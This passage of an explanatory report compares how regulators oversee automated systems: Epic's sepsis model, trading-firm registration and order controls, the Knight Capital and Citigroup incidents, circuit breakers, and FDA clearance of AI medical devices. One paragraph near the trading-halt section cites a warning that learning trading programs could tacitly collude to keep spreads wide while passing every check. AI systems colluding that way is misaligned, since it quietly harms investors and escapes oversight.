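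Andrew Wong of the University of Michigan Medical School and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in June 2021. They looked back at 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The team found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations.

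Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers told Michigan Medicine, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified cases from billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient became ill.

Later studies suggest that Michigan's poor result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range across hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Another Michigan study tested whether the model gave doctors new information. The model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment,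 according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Its inputs included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the scores that early. This removed 30% of sepsis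 cases at one site, so the results cover only patients with a usable score.

The FDA's 2022 and 2026 guidance both give a sepsis alarm as an example of a device, because it supports urgent decisions. On the FDA's reading, then, the Cures Act does not explain why the first version of Epic's model spread without review. Hospitals installed the model while the 2022 guidance was still in draft, and it was already in wide use by the time the FDA settled the question. As of August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

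Regulatory review might not have kept the model off the market, since Epic had favourable results from three sites to submit. But an outside examiner would have assessed those results, and Epic would have had to report malfunctions. Without review, the weakness became known because a university hospital that used the product had researchers who could test it.

### Trading firms that did not have to register

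Financial regulators have had more trouble deciding which firms must register than defining the software. A company that traded futures with its own money generally did not have to register with the CFTC, even if its programs sent orders all day. In November 2015 the agency proposed Regulation AT to change that. The proposal would have required a firm that used algorithms and had a direct electronic connection to an exchange to register as a "floor trader", a category dating from the trading pits. The firm would also have had to test its programs and put limits on its orders.

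The source code requirement drew the most opposition. Firms would have had to keep a repository of their code and open it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request. At the time, the CFTC needed a subpoena to get code from an unwilling firm. Traders objected that the code was their most valuable property, that a leak could ruin them, and that a subpoena gave them a chance to contest the demand. The CFTC argued that staff investigating a disrupted market need to know what the programs were built to do. Code shows only part of this, because a program's behaviour also depends on its settings and the market data it receives, and it shows even less when the program learns from data.

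The CFTC offered a compromise on Regulation AT in November 2016. The rule would cover only firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day, and staff would need a vote of the commissioners to see source code. Opponents still objected because they wanted to keep the subpoena process. The agency withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020 and adopted its Electronic Trading Risk Principles that December. The three principles require exchanges to have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders before they trade, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Every electronic order on a futures exchange therefore passes through some control, including orders from small firms that Regulation AT would not have covered. But the CFTC gained no register of the firms behind the algorithms and no new access to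 their code.

In the share market, high-frequency firms could trade off-exchange in very large volumes without joining FINRA. The law requires a registered broker or dealer to join unless it trades only on exchanges to which it belongs. An old SEC exemption, meant for floor members who occasionally traded elsewhere, allowed up to $1,000 a year of income from off-exchange business, but this limit did not count income from trading for the firm's own account through another broker. The SEC proposed closing the gap in 2015 and again in 2022. It adopted the change in August 2023 and gave firms until September 2024 to comply. The change affected roughly 60 firms. Membership also brought their trades in US government bonds into FINRA's reporting system.

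That change reached only firms already registered with the SEC. In February 2024 the agency tried to bring in others by defining more closely who counts as a "dealer" and must therefore register. Under the new rule, a firm with at least $50 million in assets would be a dealer if it regularly offered both to buy and to sell the same security near the best price, or if it earned its revenue mainly from the gap between buying and selling prices or from exchange rebates. Many high-frequency firms trade this way. The rule mattered most in government bonds, where some large trading firms were not registered. Hedge fund and cryptocurrency groups sued, and in November 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down, finding that the SEC had erased a long-standing distinction between dealers, who serve customers, and traders, who buy and sell for themselves. The SEC dropped its appeal in February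 2025.

The European Union bases its authorisation requirement on how a firm trades. Under MiFID II, a firm that trades only its own money often needs no authorisation, but it loses that exemption if it uses a high-frequency technique. Such a technique combines equipment designed to minimise delay (such as a server housed beside the exchange's own), a system that decides on orders without human intervention, and a high rate of messages. EU rules set that rate at an average of two messages a second in any one instrument, or four a second across all instruments on a venue. The requirement applies whether or not the firm has customers, so the argument that defeated the American dealer rule would not work in Europe.

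Numerical thresholds are clear, but they go out of date quickly, and a slower program that learns its own strategy may be harder to supervise than a fast one with fixed rules. *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl) argues that existing safeguards are obsolete for trading systems based on machine learning and calls for requirements that match the risks of each use. A regulator would then have to know what each firm uses its systems for, which is harder to find out than how many messages those systems send.

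### How wide the definitions should be

The best argument for narrow definitions is that review costs money and can keep useful products from patients. Sandalow and colleagues report that some makers have abandoned promising tools because of the cost and complexity of FDA authorisation. For a program that reminds people to take their medicine, almost any review would cost more than the harm it prevents. FDA commissioner Marty Makary made a related argument about tools that simply provide information, as ChatGPT and Google do. He said the agency could not shut such a product down over one inaccurate result and should guard against major safety concerns (quoted in Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026).

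Companies could also make a free speech argument. Mondaq's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry That Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* raised the possibility that WHOOP or others would assert a constitutional right to market such products for wellness as long as their claims are true. The FDA closed WHOOP's case without a court ruling on that argument.

These arguments are strongest for products whose failures are mild or obvious, and weaker for the Epic model, which for years missed most cases of a deadly condition at hospitals that mostly had no way to notice. Narrow definitions also change what companies build. Sandalow and colleagues describe makers who avoid explicit medical claims or present a product as a wellness tool to stay outside the FDA's reach, while consumers may not realise that nobody has reviewed it. Kim objects to treating medical AI as a device, because rules designed for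 catheters and leg braces test AI poorly even when they apply. Kim suggests regulating it as a drug or giving it a centre of its own. Either change would address weak review but do little about software that Congress has excluded.

Trade secrets are a better reason to restrict who sees a firm's code than to leave the firm unregistered. The CFTC could have stopped seeking access to source code and kept the registration plan, which would at least have given it a list of the firms whose programs trade futures.

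In the United States, narrowing coverage has also been easier than widening it. The FDA relaxed two policies in one day. The SEC took eight years to bring roughly 60 firms into FINRA, the CFTC spent nearly five years on a registration plan it then dropped, and the dealer rule lasted less than ten months. This is partly because an agency can exercise enforcement discretion just by issuing a statement, while a new duty usually needs a rule that can survive a lawsuit. The FDA could withdraw its 2026 concessions on single recommendations as quickly as it made them, but by then hospitals may have built their work around the software.

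## Controls on automated trading: order limits and trading halts

A firm covered by the rules can still send a disastrous order, and a trading program can repeat it thousands of times before anyone notices. US rules try to prevent this by requiring brokers to check each order before sending it and exchanges to pause trading when prices move too far. The pension fund's order to sell 500,000 shares, worth $10 million at $20 a share, can illustrate how these controls work.

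### Checks before an order leaves the broker

Until 2011 some brokers let customers send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's identity, with no checks. Traders called this "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for the orders but might not know about them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the Market Access Rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

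The rule requires brokers to automatically check each order before it goes to an exchange or similar venue, and to reject any order that fails. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) lists the financial checks, which are shown here with invented limits for the pension fund.

| Check | What the broker's system might reject |
|---|---|
| Credit or capital limit | Any order that takes the fund's total above $50 million |
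| Price | An order to sell at $2 when the market price is $20 |
| Size | An order for 500 million shares |
| Duplicates | The same child order arriving for the hundredth time in a second |

The rule requires "appropriate" limits and "reasonably designed" controls rather than specific numbers, because an order that is normal for a pension fund could be absurd for a small investor. Some firms told the SEC that parts of this wording were vague, and one feared that a broker could break the rule by failing to fine-tune its limits. The SEC kept the flexible wording. It expected brokers to look into each customer's business and finances, record why they chose a limit, and change it when circumstances changed.

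The credit check counts orders as the broker sends them, because a fast program could run up large commitments before the first trades were confirmed. This makes firms that cancel most of their orders look more exposed than they are, so brokers may discount unfilled orders if they have a sound model of how many will trade. A broker may also divide a customer's limit between exchanges, but it must then assume the customer has used up the limit everywhere else. If a $1 million limit is split evenly between five exchanges, each gets $200,000, and credit left over at one cannot move to another.

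The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks, so it can't rely on a customer's assurance that the customer has its own checks. It must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The SEC estimated that the 1,375 affected brokers would initially spend about $114 million in total.

### Exchange systems and European testing rules

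An exchange's own computers can fail too. Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014 after several such failures, covers exchanges, clearing houses and the larger off-exchange venues. They must test their systems, maintain enough capacity and security, and keep backups that can restore trading by the next business day. They must also report serious problems to the SEC at once and follow up in writing within 24 hours. The regulation does not cover brokers, and in 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal to include the largest ones.

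The European Union regulates the programs more directly. Since January 2018, detailed rules under MiFID II, known as RTS 6, have required investment firms to test a trading algorithm away from the live market before first using it and before any substantial update. They must then release the algorithm with preset limits on what it can trade. Once a year, they must check that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. During trading, staff must monitor the algorithms and receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. Each firm also needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders on every market.

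FINRA's guidance recommends many of the same practices to US firms, but RTS 6 makes them compulsory. Under both, firms do the testing themselves.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The broker Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, the NYSE was due to start a new program for small investors' orders. Knight had updated its router, the software that splits parent orders into child orders and sends them to market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

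The router still contained the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. Knight meant the 2012 update to replace Power Peg, and the new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. In late July a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

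From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it had no counter to stop it. Staff looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market, and they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which switched on Power Peg there too.

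In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about four times what the SEC had expected the whole industry to spend to set up its controls. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

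The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for about a year, but the SEC found that several controls were missing. The router did not compare the orders it sent with the orders it had received. Knight capped how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including these 212. The unwanted shares went into a holding account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about one second.

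Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no company-wide capital limit that could block orders, no requirement for a second technician to check new code on the router, and no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department led a review and concluded that the firm complied. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk accidentally used leftover test data to produce live prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not look for similar ones.

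In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when the certificate should have said that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error but still treated it as a violation. Correct wording would not have stopped the router either, because the chief executive was relying on the same incomplete reviews.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the first enforcement action under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). European-style testing might not have caught the mistake, because the new code worked on the servers that had it. A kill switch would have helped more, if staff had known when to use it.

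### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Nearly ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader entered that value in the field for the number of units, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, according to The TRADE's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*.

Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, before the trader cancelled the order. Some European share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes. The FCA (2024) found that Citigroup had no hard block (a control that nobody at the desk can override) to reject the whole basket. The trader was able to dismiss a pop-up warning without scrolling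 down to read all the alerts in it. Staff who monitored trading in real time were also too slow to escalate alerts.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, fined it another £33.9 million, partly for breaking the authority's rule on algorithmic trading (*Final Notice*, 2024).

Knight's accident began with a software update and Citigroup's with a typing error, but at both firms the limits could not stop the whole flow of orders, and the people watching screens did not compensate for this. Citigroup was luckier because its algorithm sold slowly enough for the trader to cancel most of the order.

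Weak controls are still common enough that FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists the failings its examiners find. Some firms set limits too high for their business, or let an exchange set the limits for them. Others exempt certain types of order from their price checks, a gap like the one at Knight. But accidents and inspection findings give a one-sided view of the rule, because the public seldom hears when a broker's system rejects a mistaken order. Nobody outside the industry can tell how many disasters the checks have prevented.

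### Pausing trading in one share

US exchanges have a second safeguard, called limit up–limit down, for bad orders that get past the broker. During normal trading hours, it sets a price band around each share's reference price, which is usually the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band extends 5% either side if the company belongs to the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 index, and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands.

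Suppose the pension fund's shares are in the 5% group and have averaged $20.00 over the past five minutes:

- Lower limit: $20.00 × (1 − 0.05) = $19.00
- Upper limit: $20.00 × (1 + 0.05) = $21.00

Exchanges do not carry out trades outside these limits. If the lowest offer falls to the lower limit of $19.00, buyers have 15 seconds to buy all the shares offered at that price. If they don't, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction. The reference price changes when the five-minute average moves by at least 1%. If the reference price falls to $19.60, the lower limit becomes $18.62.

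The bands prevent trades at absurd prices, which could still happen under the 2010 pilot because it paused trading in a share only after the price had moved 10%.

European exchanges also pause trading in individual shares. The London Stock Exchange did so 9,700 times in 2014, according to a UK regulator quoted in *Regulators Focus on Electronic Trading* (Basar, 2016). Some pauses followed news, and others followed careless or incorrect orders. Three-quarters of the pauses were in shares that seldom trade, and only 14 were in the large companies of the FTSE 100. MiFID II has since made circuit breakers compulsory on all EU trading venues.

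The American price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015. Worries about China's economy had pushed prices down before the US market opened, and many shares opened late. That day the system paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds.

Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which own baskets of shares and are themselves traded like shares. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Many shares in the baskets were paused or had not yet opened for trading, so these firms could not tell what the funds were worth or protect themselves against losses, and they traded less. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter while the index was down about 5%.

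The bands could then slow the recovery. If a sudden sale pushed a fund down to $15 when its holdings were worth $19, a 10% band around $15 would block any trade above $16.50, including trades at the correct price. The system treated each security separately, although a fund's price depends on the shares inside it.

Exchanges later changed how paused securities reopen. Some extend the reopening auction to wait for more orders if the price would be too far from a reference level. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that after the market-wide halts of March 2020, trading was less likely to pause again within 30 minutes in funds on exchanges with this procedure than in funds on Nasdaq, which had not yet adopted it for those halts.

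### Pausing the whole market

The market-wide circuit breakers compare the S&P 500 with its closing level on the previous day.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | If it closed at 5,000 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | 4,350 | Another 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 20% | 4,000 | Trading ends for the day |

Regulators and exchanges took several attempts to reach these figures. The first version, in 1988, set limits in points on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, when a 250-point drop was a fall of about 12%. As share prices rose, the same drop in points became a much smaller percentage. In October 1997, a 350-point drop, by then only 4.5%, halted trading, and a second halt closed the market early with the index down about 7%. The SEC's staff concluded that the limits had become far too low. The exchanges switched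 to percentages in 1998 and set the first limit at 10%, which the Flash Crash did not reach. They have used the present limits since 2013.

The 7% halt was first used in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The Working Group, made up of the exchanges and FINRA with advisers from large trading and investment firms, recorded four halts in eight trading days.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Change at the close |
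|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked in the stock market, where more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time and every S&P 500 company was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. They worked less well in the futures market, where the Chicago exchange CME halted trading manually after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

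Whether the halts did any good is harder to establish. Prices became steadier after trading resumed, so the Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But its members ran or used the system they were judging, and prices might have settled anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared shares with a control group to try to isolate the effect of the halts. It found that prices were more volatile immediately after reopening and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but also that trading volume rose and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The halts seem to have brought buyers back but worsened trading conditions for a few minutes.

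### Whether a halt draws prices towards it

Traders have long suspected that a circuit breaker can cause the fall it is supposed to stop, an idea known as the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explain why this might happen. Investors cannot sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so some want to own fewer shares before it begins. Their selling pushes prices down, which brings the market closer to the level that triggers a halt and makes other investors more anxious to sell.

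To test the model, the researchers examined trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the next halt. As the market approached a halt, prices swung more, further falls became more likely and trading increased. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an account of the research for MIT's business school, that volatility rose faster the closer the market came to a halt.

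China's experience fits this explanation. In January 2016 it introduced a market-wide circuit breaker with a first limit of 5%, although prices there routinely moved more than in the United States. Price moves triggered it on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey that a limit should be wide compared with a market's normal movements. Chen also saw no obvious signs that the US market had stopped functioning in March 2020, and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts.

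Studies disagree about the magnet effect. The Working Group pointed out that the S&P 500 fell 6.1% on 11 March 2020 without reaching the 7% limit. On the days with halts, the index fell further after trading resumed, but it settled at levels with no particular connection to the 7% or 13% limits. This evidence doesn't really address the magnet effect, which concerns how prices behave as they approach a limit rather than where they end up.

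*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, reports that the federation's researchers found traders held back from aggressive orders just before the four March 2020 halts, rather than rushing to sell. But the federation represents exchanges, which have an interest in defending their own rules, and four halts are a small sample.

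Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied a much larger sample of 3,271 short interruptions on two European trading venues. Trading became calmer as prices approached the trigger. This is good evidence against a magnet effect for short pauses, but it may not contradict Chen and colleagues. In their model, investors sell because a halt could trap them, and a brief interruption traps them for less time than a market-wide halt.

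It is also hard to know how much of the pattern in the futures data the halt caused, because markets usually become more volatile as they fall, with or without a circuit breaker. On balance, the evidence favours pauses for single shares and is mixed for market-wide halts, especially those with tight limits. In Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020), a source at a European exchange similarly said that single-share halts had worked well but market-wide ones could add to uncertainty. Even the World Federation of Exchanges found that firms were more reluctant to offer trades after a market-wide halt than after a pause in one share.

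Chen would prefer regulators to look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. That would avoid halting a market that is reacting sensibly to bad news. But someone would have to decide what counts as disorder while prices were collapsing, whereas a computer can apply a 7% limit within about a second. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) still describes circuit breakers as "ill-understood and understudied", 36 years after US exchanges adopted them.

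### Markets without brakes

The US price bands and market-wide halts apply only in normal trading hours. Optiver, a large trading firm, argues in its position paper *Market-wide circuit breakers* that coordinated halts should also cover the hours before the market opens. Direct trading in US government bonds has no equivalent of the single-share pause, despite the sharp price swings of October 2014. Currencies and cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many separate venues, and no common halt covers them all.

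Markets for ordinary goods have no such controls either. Peter Atanasoff, a former finance consultant, gave IT Brew the example of a retailer whose AI agent responds to news of tariffs by searching a marketplace of suppliers for the best price and ordering a year's stock from China. If many retailers' agents did the same, demand and prices could surge with no mechanism to stop them. Such a mechanism would be difficult to build because orders for goods go to thousands of separate sellers, and the goods differ. A share exchange can halt trading because all its orders pass through its computers and every share has a single, constantly updated price.

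### Why halts miss slow failures

Trading halts are most useful when a failure is sudden and a short delay helps to fix it. During a five-minute pause, a firm can find a faulty program or check whether a price is real, and buyers have time to return. The trigger is easy to define because a sudden failure moves the price far from where it was a few minutes earlier.

A slow fall can avoid triggering a pause. Suppose a $20 share loses 1% of its value every five minutes. Its reference price falls with it, so the share never gets near the edge of its 5% band. After the 78 five-minute periods in a normal trading day, the share would be worth about $9.13 ($20 × 0.99^78), having lost more than half its value without a pause. The market-wide limits reset each morning, so the S&P 500 could fall 6% a day for ten days, losing 46% in total, without triggering a halt.

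Some slow failures do not involve a fall in prices. Azzutti and colleagues warn that trading programs which learn from experience could collude without being instructed to. For example, each might learn to keep a slightly wider gap between its buying and selling prices because competing harder earns it less. Every order would have a normal size and a reasonable price, so it would pass the broker's checks and stay within the price bands. Investors would pay a little too much on each trade, and if someone halted the market for 15 minutes, the programs would resume the same behavior when it reopened.

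## Clearing medical software and its later changes

A trading halt limits the damage after a failure has begun. The FDA reviews most AI medical devices before anyone can sell them, so its reviewers have a chance to catch a program that is slightly wrong for many patients and would never set off an alarm. But the FDA clears nearly all these programs through its 510(k) process, in which reviewers mainly ask whether the program is as good as an older product.

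### Comparing a new program with an old one

Suppose a company has trained a neural network to mark possible tumours on chest scans, and an older program on the market does the same job using rules engineers wrote by hand. The Congressional Research Service describes substantial equivalence as covering intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. In this case, that would mean four steps.

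1. **Choose a predicate.** The company picks the older program. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the predicate establishes the new product's classification, any special requirements for its type, and the information the FDA needs to judge equivalence. A company that is unsure can ask the agency first.
2. **Show the same intended use.** Both programs mark spots for a radiologist to check. If the new one sent a diagnosis straight to patients, it would have a different use and would probably need De Novo review or premarket approval.
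3. **Compare the technology.** A neural network works differently from hand-written rules, but the two can still be equivalent if the difference raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Either program could miss a tumour or mark a harmless spot, so the company can argue that the questions are the same.
4. **Supply test results.** The company might run its program on several hundred stored scans with known diagnoses, and show that it finds tumours about as well as the predicate without marking many more harmless spots.

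None of these steps tests whether patients live longer or avoid unnecessary operations because a hospital uses the program. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that analyses deposits in heart arteries, points out that clearance also doesn't certify that two products would give the same answer for the same patient.

### Chains of predicates

Once the FDA clears the neural network, another company can use it as a predicate. A chain of predicates can go back to devices that were already on sale in 1976, when Congress created the route. Congress let those devices serve as the first predicates, although nobody had systematically reviewed them for safety and effectiveness.

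*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced the chains of predicates behind AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI. For some blood-testing and radiology products, the most recent predicate with an AI component dated from 2001. The AI's task also changed often from one device to the next, especially in radiology, which the study described as a safety concern.

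The pattern continued in 2024. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified 141 different predicates for that year's 510(k) clearances, and 50 of them did not use AI. The predicates had a median age of 2.2 years, and the oldest dated from 2006, but even a recent predicate may have been cleared through a chain of older ones.

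*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 1,227 of the FDA's public summaries and record how each device differed from its predicate. About 66% of the summaries described major changes to the algorithm or software features, and 30% described a change in clinical use, target condition or patient group. In 16%, the device covered a new body part or many more body parts. For example, one product was for the heart and lungs, while its predicate was for the heart and bladder. These percentages are approximate, because the model's answers matched those of human readers only 70% to 83% of the time on these points.

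The law requires a new program to have the same intended use as its predicate, but the FDA can define that use broadly enough for the details to change. Small losses of accuracy could also add up. Suppose each new program may find up to two percentage points fewer tumours than its predicate and still count as equivalent. If the first program found 90% of tumours, the fifth one after it could find only 80%, even though each had passed. Steady decline is unlikely, since companies usually want to advertise an improvement, but 510(k) does not require anyone to compare the last program with the first.

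### The evidence behind cleared devices

IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* reports that 1,553 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list in September 2026 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo, and 21 through premarket approval.

A company can test its program retrospectively, on records of past patients, or prospectively, by collecting new cases. Retrospective tests are inexpensive and suit narrow questions, such as whether a program finds tumours that doctors later confirmed. They show less clearly how a program will perform with the patients and equipment found in daily use.

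*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. It found a clinical performance study for 505 (56%) and none for 218 (24%). For the other 180, public documents left it unclear whether there had been one. Li and colleagues found that the share of summaries describing a prospective test had stayed at around 10% since 1995. Only 27% described a test of people using the device, although many of these products are meant to assist a person and depend on how that person reacts.

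Testing at more than one site has become more common. Li and colleagues found that the share of summaries mentioning it rose from 20% to over 50%. Multi-site testing matters because a program can learn the quirks of one hospital's scanners and patients. Stanford HAI's *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (2022) describes an experiment with a program for detecting collapsed lungs, which showed that single-site testing can hide a loss of accuracy at other sites.

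Evidence that patients benefit is rare. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every device on the list in December 2025 and linked 34 devices to a registered trial. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or ability to function. The search relied mainly on registration numbers in FDA summaries, so it probably missed some trials, but even several times as many would cover only a small fraction of the devices.

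Results for different groups of patients are also scarce. According to Almarie and colleagues, of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, 73 had summaries that gave the sex of the patients in the tests and 26 gave their race or ethnicity. This was better than in earlier years, but counts of who took part don't show how well the program worked for each group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* reviewed 545 published studies of radiology products and found that only 77 gave both the number of patients in a group and the program's performance for that group. A program could therefore miss more disease in one group for years while its average accuracy looked good.

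All the studies of FDA summaries may miss evidence that the agency's reviewers saw, because the summaries average 11 pages and a full submission often runs to hundreds. But hospitals have to choose products using the public record. Only 29% of summaries for devices authorised in 2024 gave both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the device identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly passes). Without both figures, a buyer cannot tell whether a program finds more disease only because it raises more alarms.

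### The 2011 verdict and the defence of 510(k)

Before AI devices were common, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, to review the 510(k) route. In July 2011 the Institute concluded that 510(k) was not designed to determine whether a device was safe and effective, and could not be made to do so as long as the standard was equivalence to an earlier device. It recommended that the FDA put its resources into designing a replacement that combined review before sale with better monitoring afterwards. It did not claim that the devices already on the market were unsafe.

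The FDA declined to abolish the route, and Congress kept the equivalence standard when it revised device law in 2012. The agency made smaller changes instead. In 2014 it issued new guidance on judging equivalence, and in 2018 it began encouraging companies to use predicates no more than ten years old. In 2023 it proposed guidance on choosing predicates with a good safety record. These changes discourage the worst choices of predicate but don't address the Institute's main objection.

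The 510(k) route is worth keeping for some products, partly because it is faster. Almarie and colleagues found that the median 510(k) review of an AI device took 151 days in 2024, compared with 372 days for De Novo. All 168 AI devices authorised that year were in the moderate-risk class. A full clinical trial for every small improvement to a measuring tool would be expensive, and doctors would learn little from it.

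Supporters can add that few injuries have come to light. The study of 2019–2021 clearances found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because doctors can't report that a program missed a tumour if they never find out.

Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of devices with one. After they adjusted for other differences between devices, the gap narrowed and the estimates were very uncertain. The defence of 510(k) is therefore most convincing when a device has a well-tested predicate and its user can easily spot a mistake, and less convincing when a long chain of comparisons replaces testing.

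### Software that changes after clearance

Even good evidence applies only to the version the company tested. The company generally has to make a new submission for a significant change or, if the device has premarket approval, for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

Those rules discourage frequent improvement. A company that retrains its program every three months would have the next version ready before the FDA finished a typical 151-day review of the last one. It could sell a fixed version instead, but that version may become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and treat new kinds of patients. The FDA has tried two ways around this problem: vetting the company and approving the changes in advance.

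### Vetting companies instead of products

The FDA launched its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot in July 2017. Under the plan, which resembled the way financial regulators license firms, the agency would assess how well a company designed, tested and maintained its software. A company that passed could sell some products without individual review and get a shorter review for others, provided it monitored them after sale.

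More than 100 companies applied, according to Applied Clinical Trials, and the FDA chose nine, including Apple. It chose so few because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or companies identical questions.

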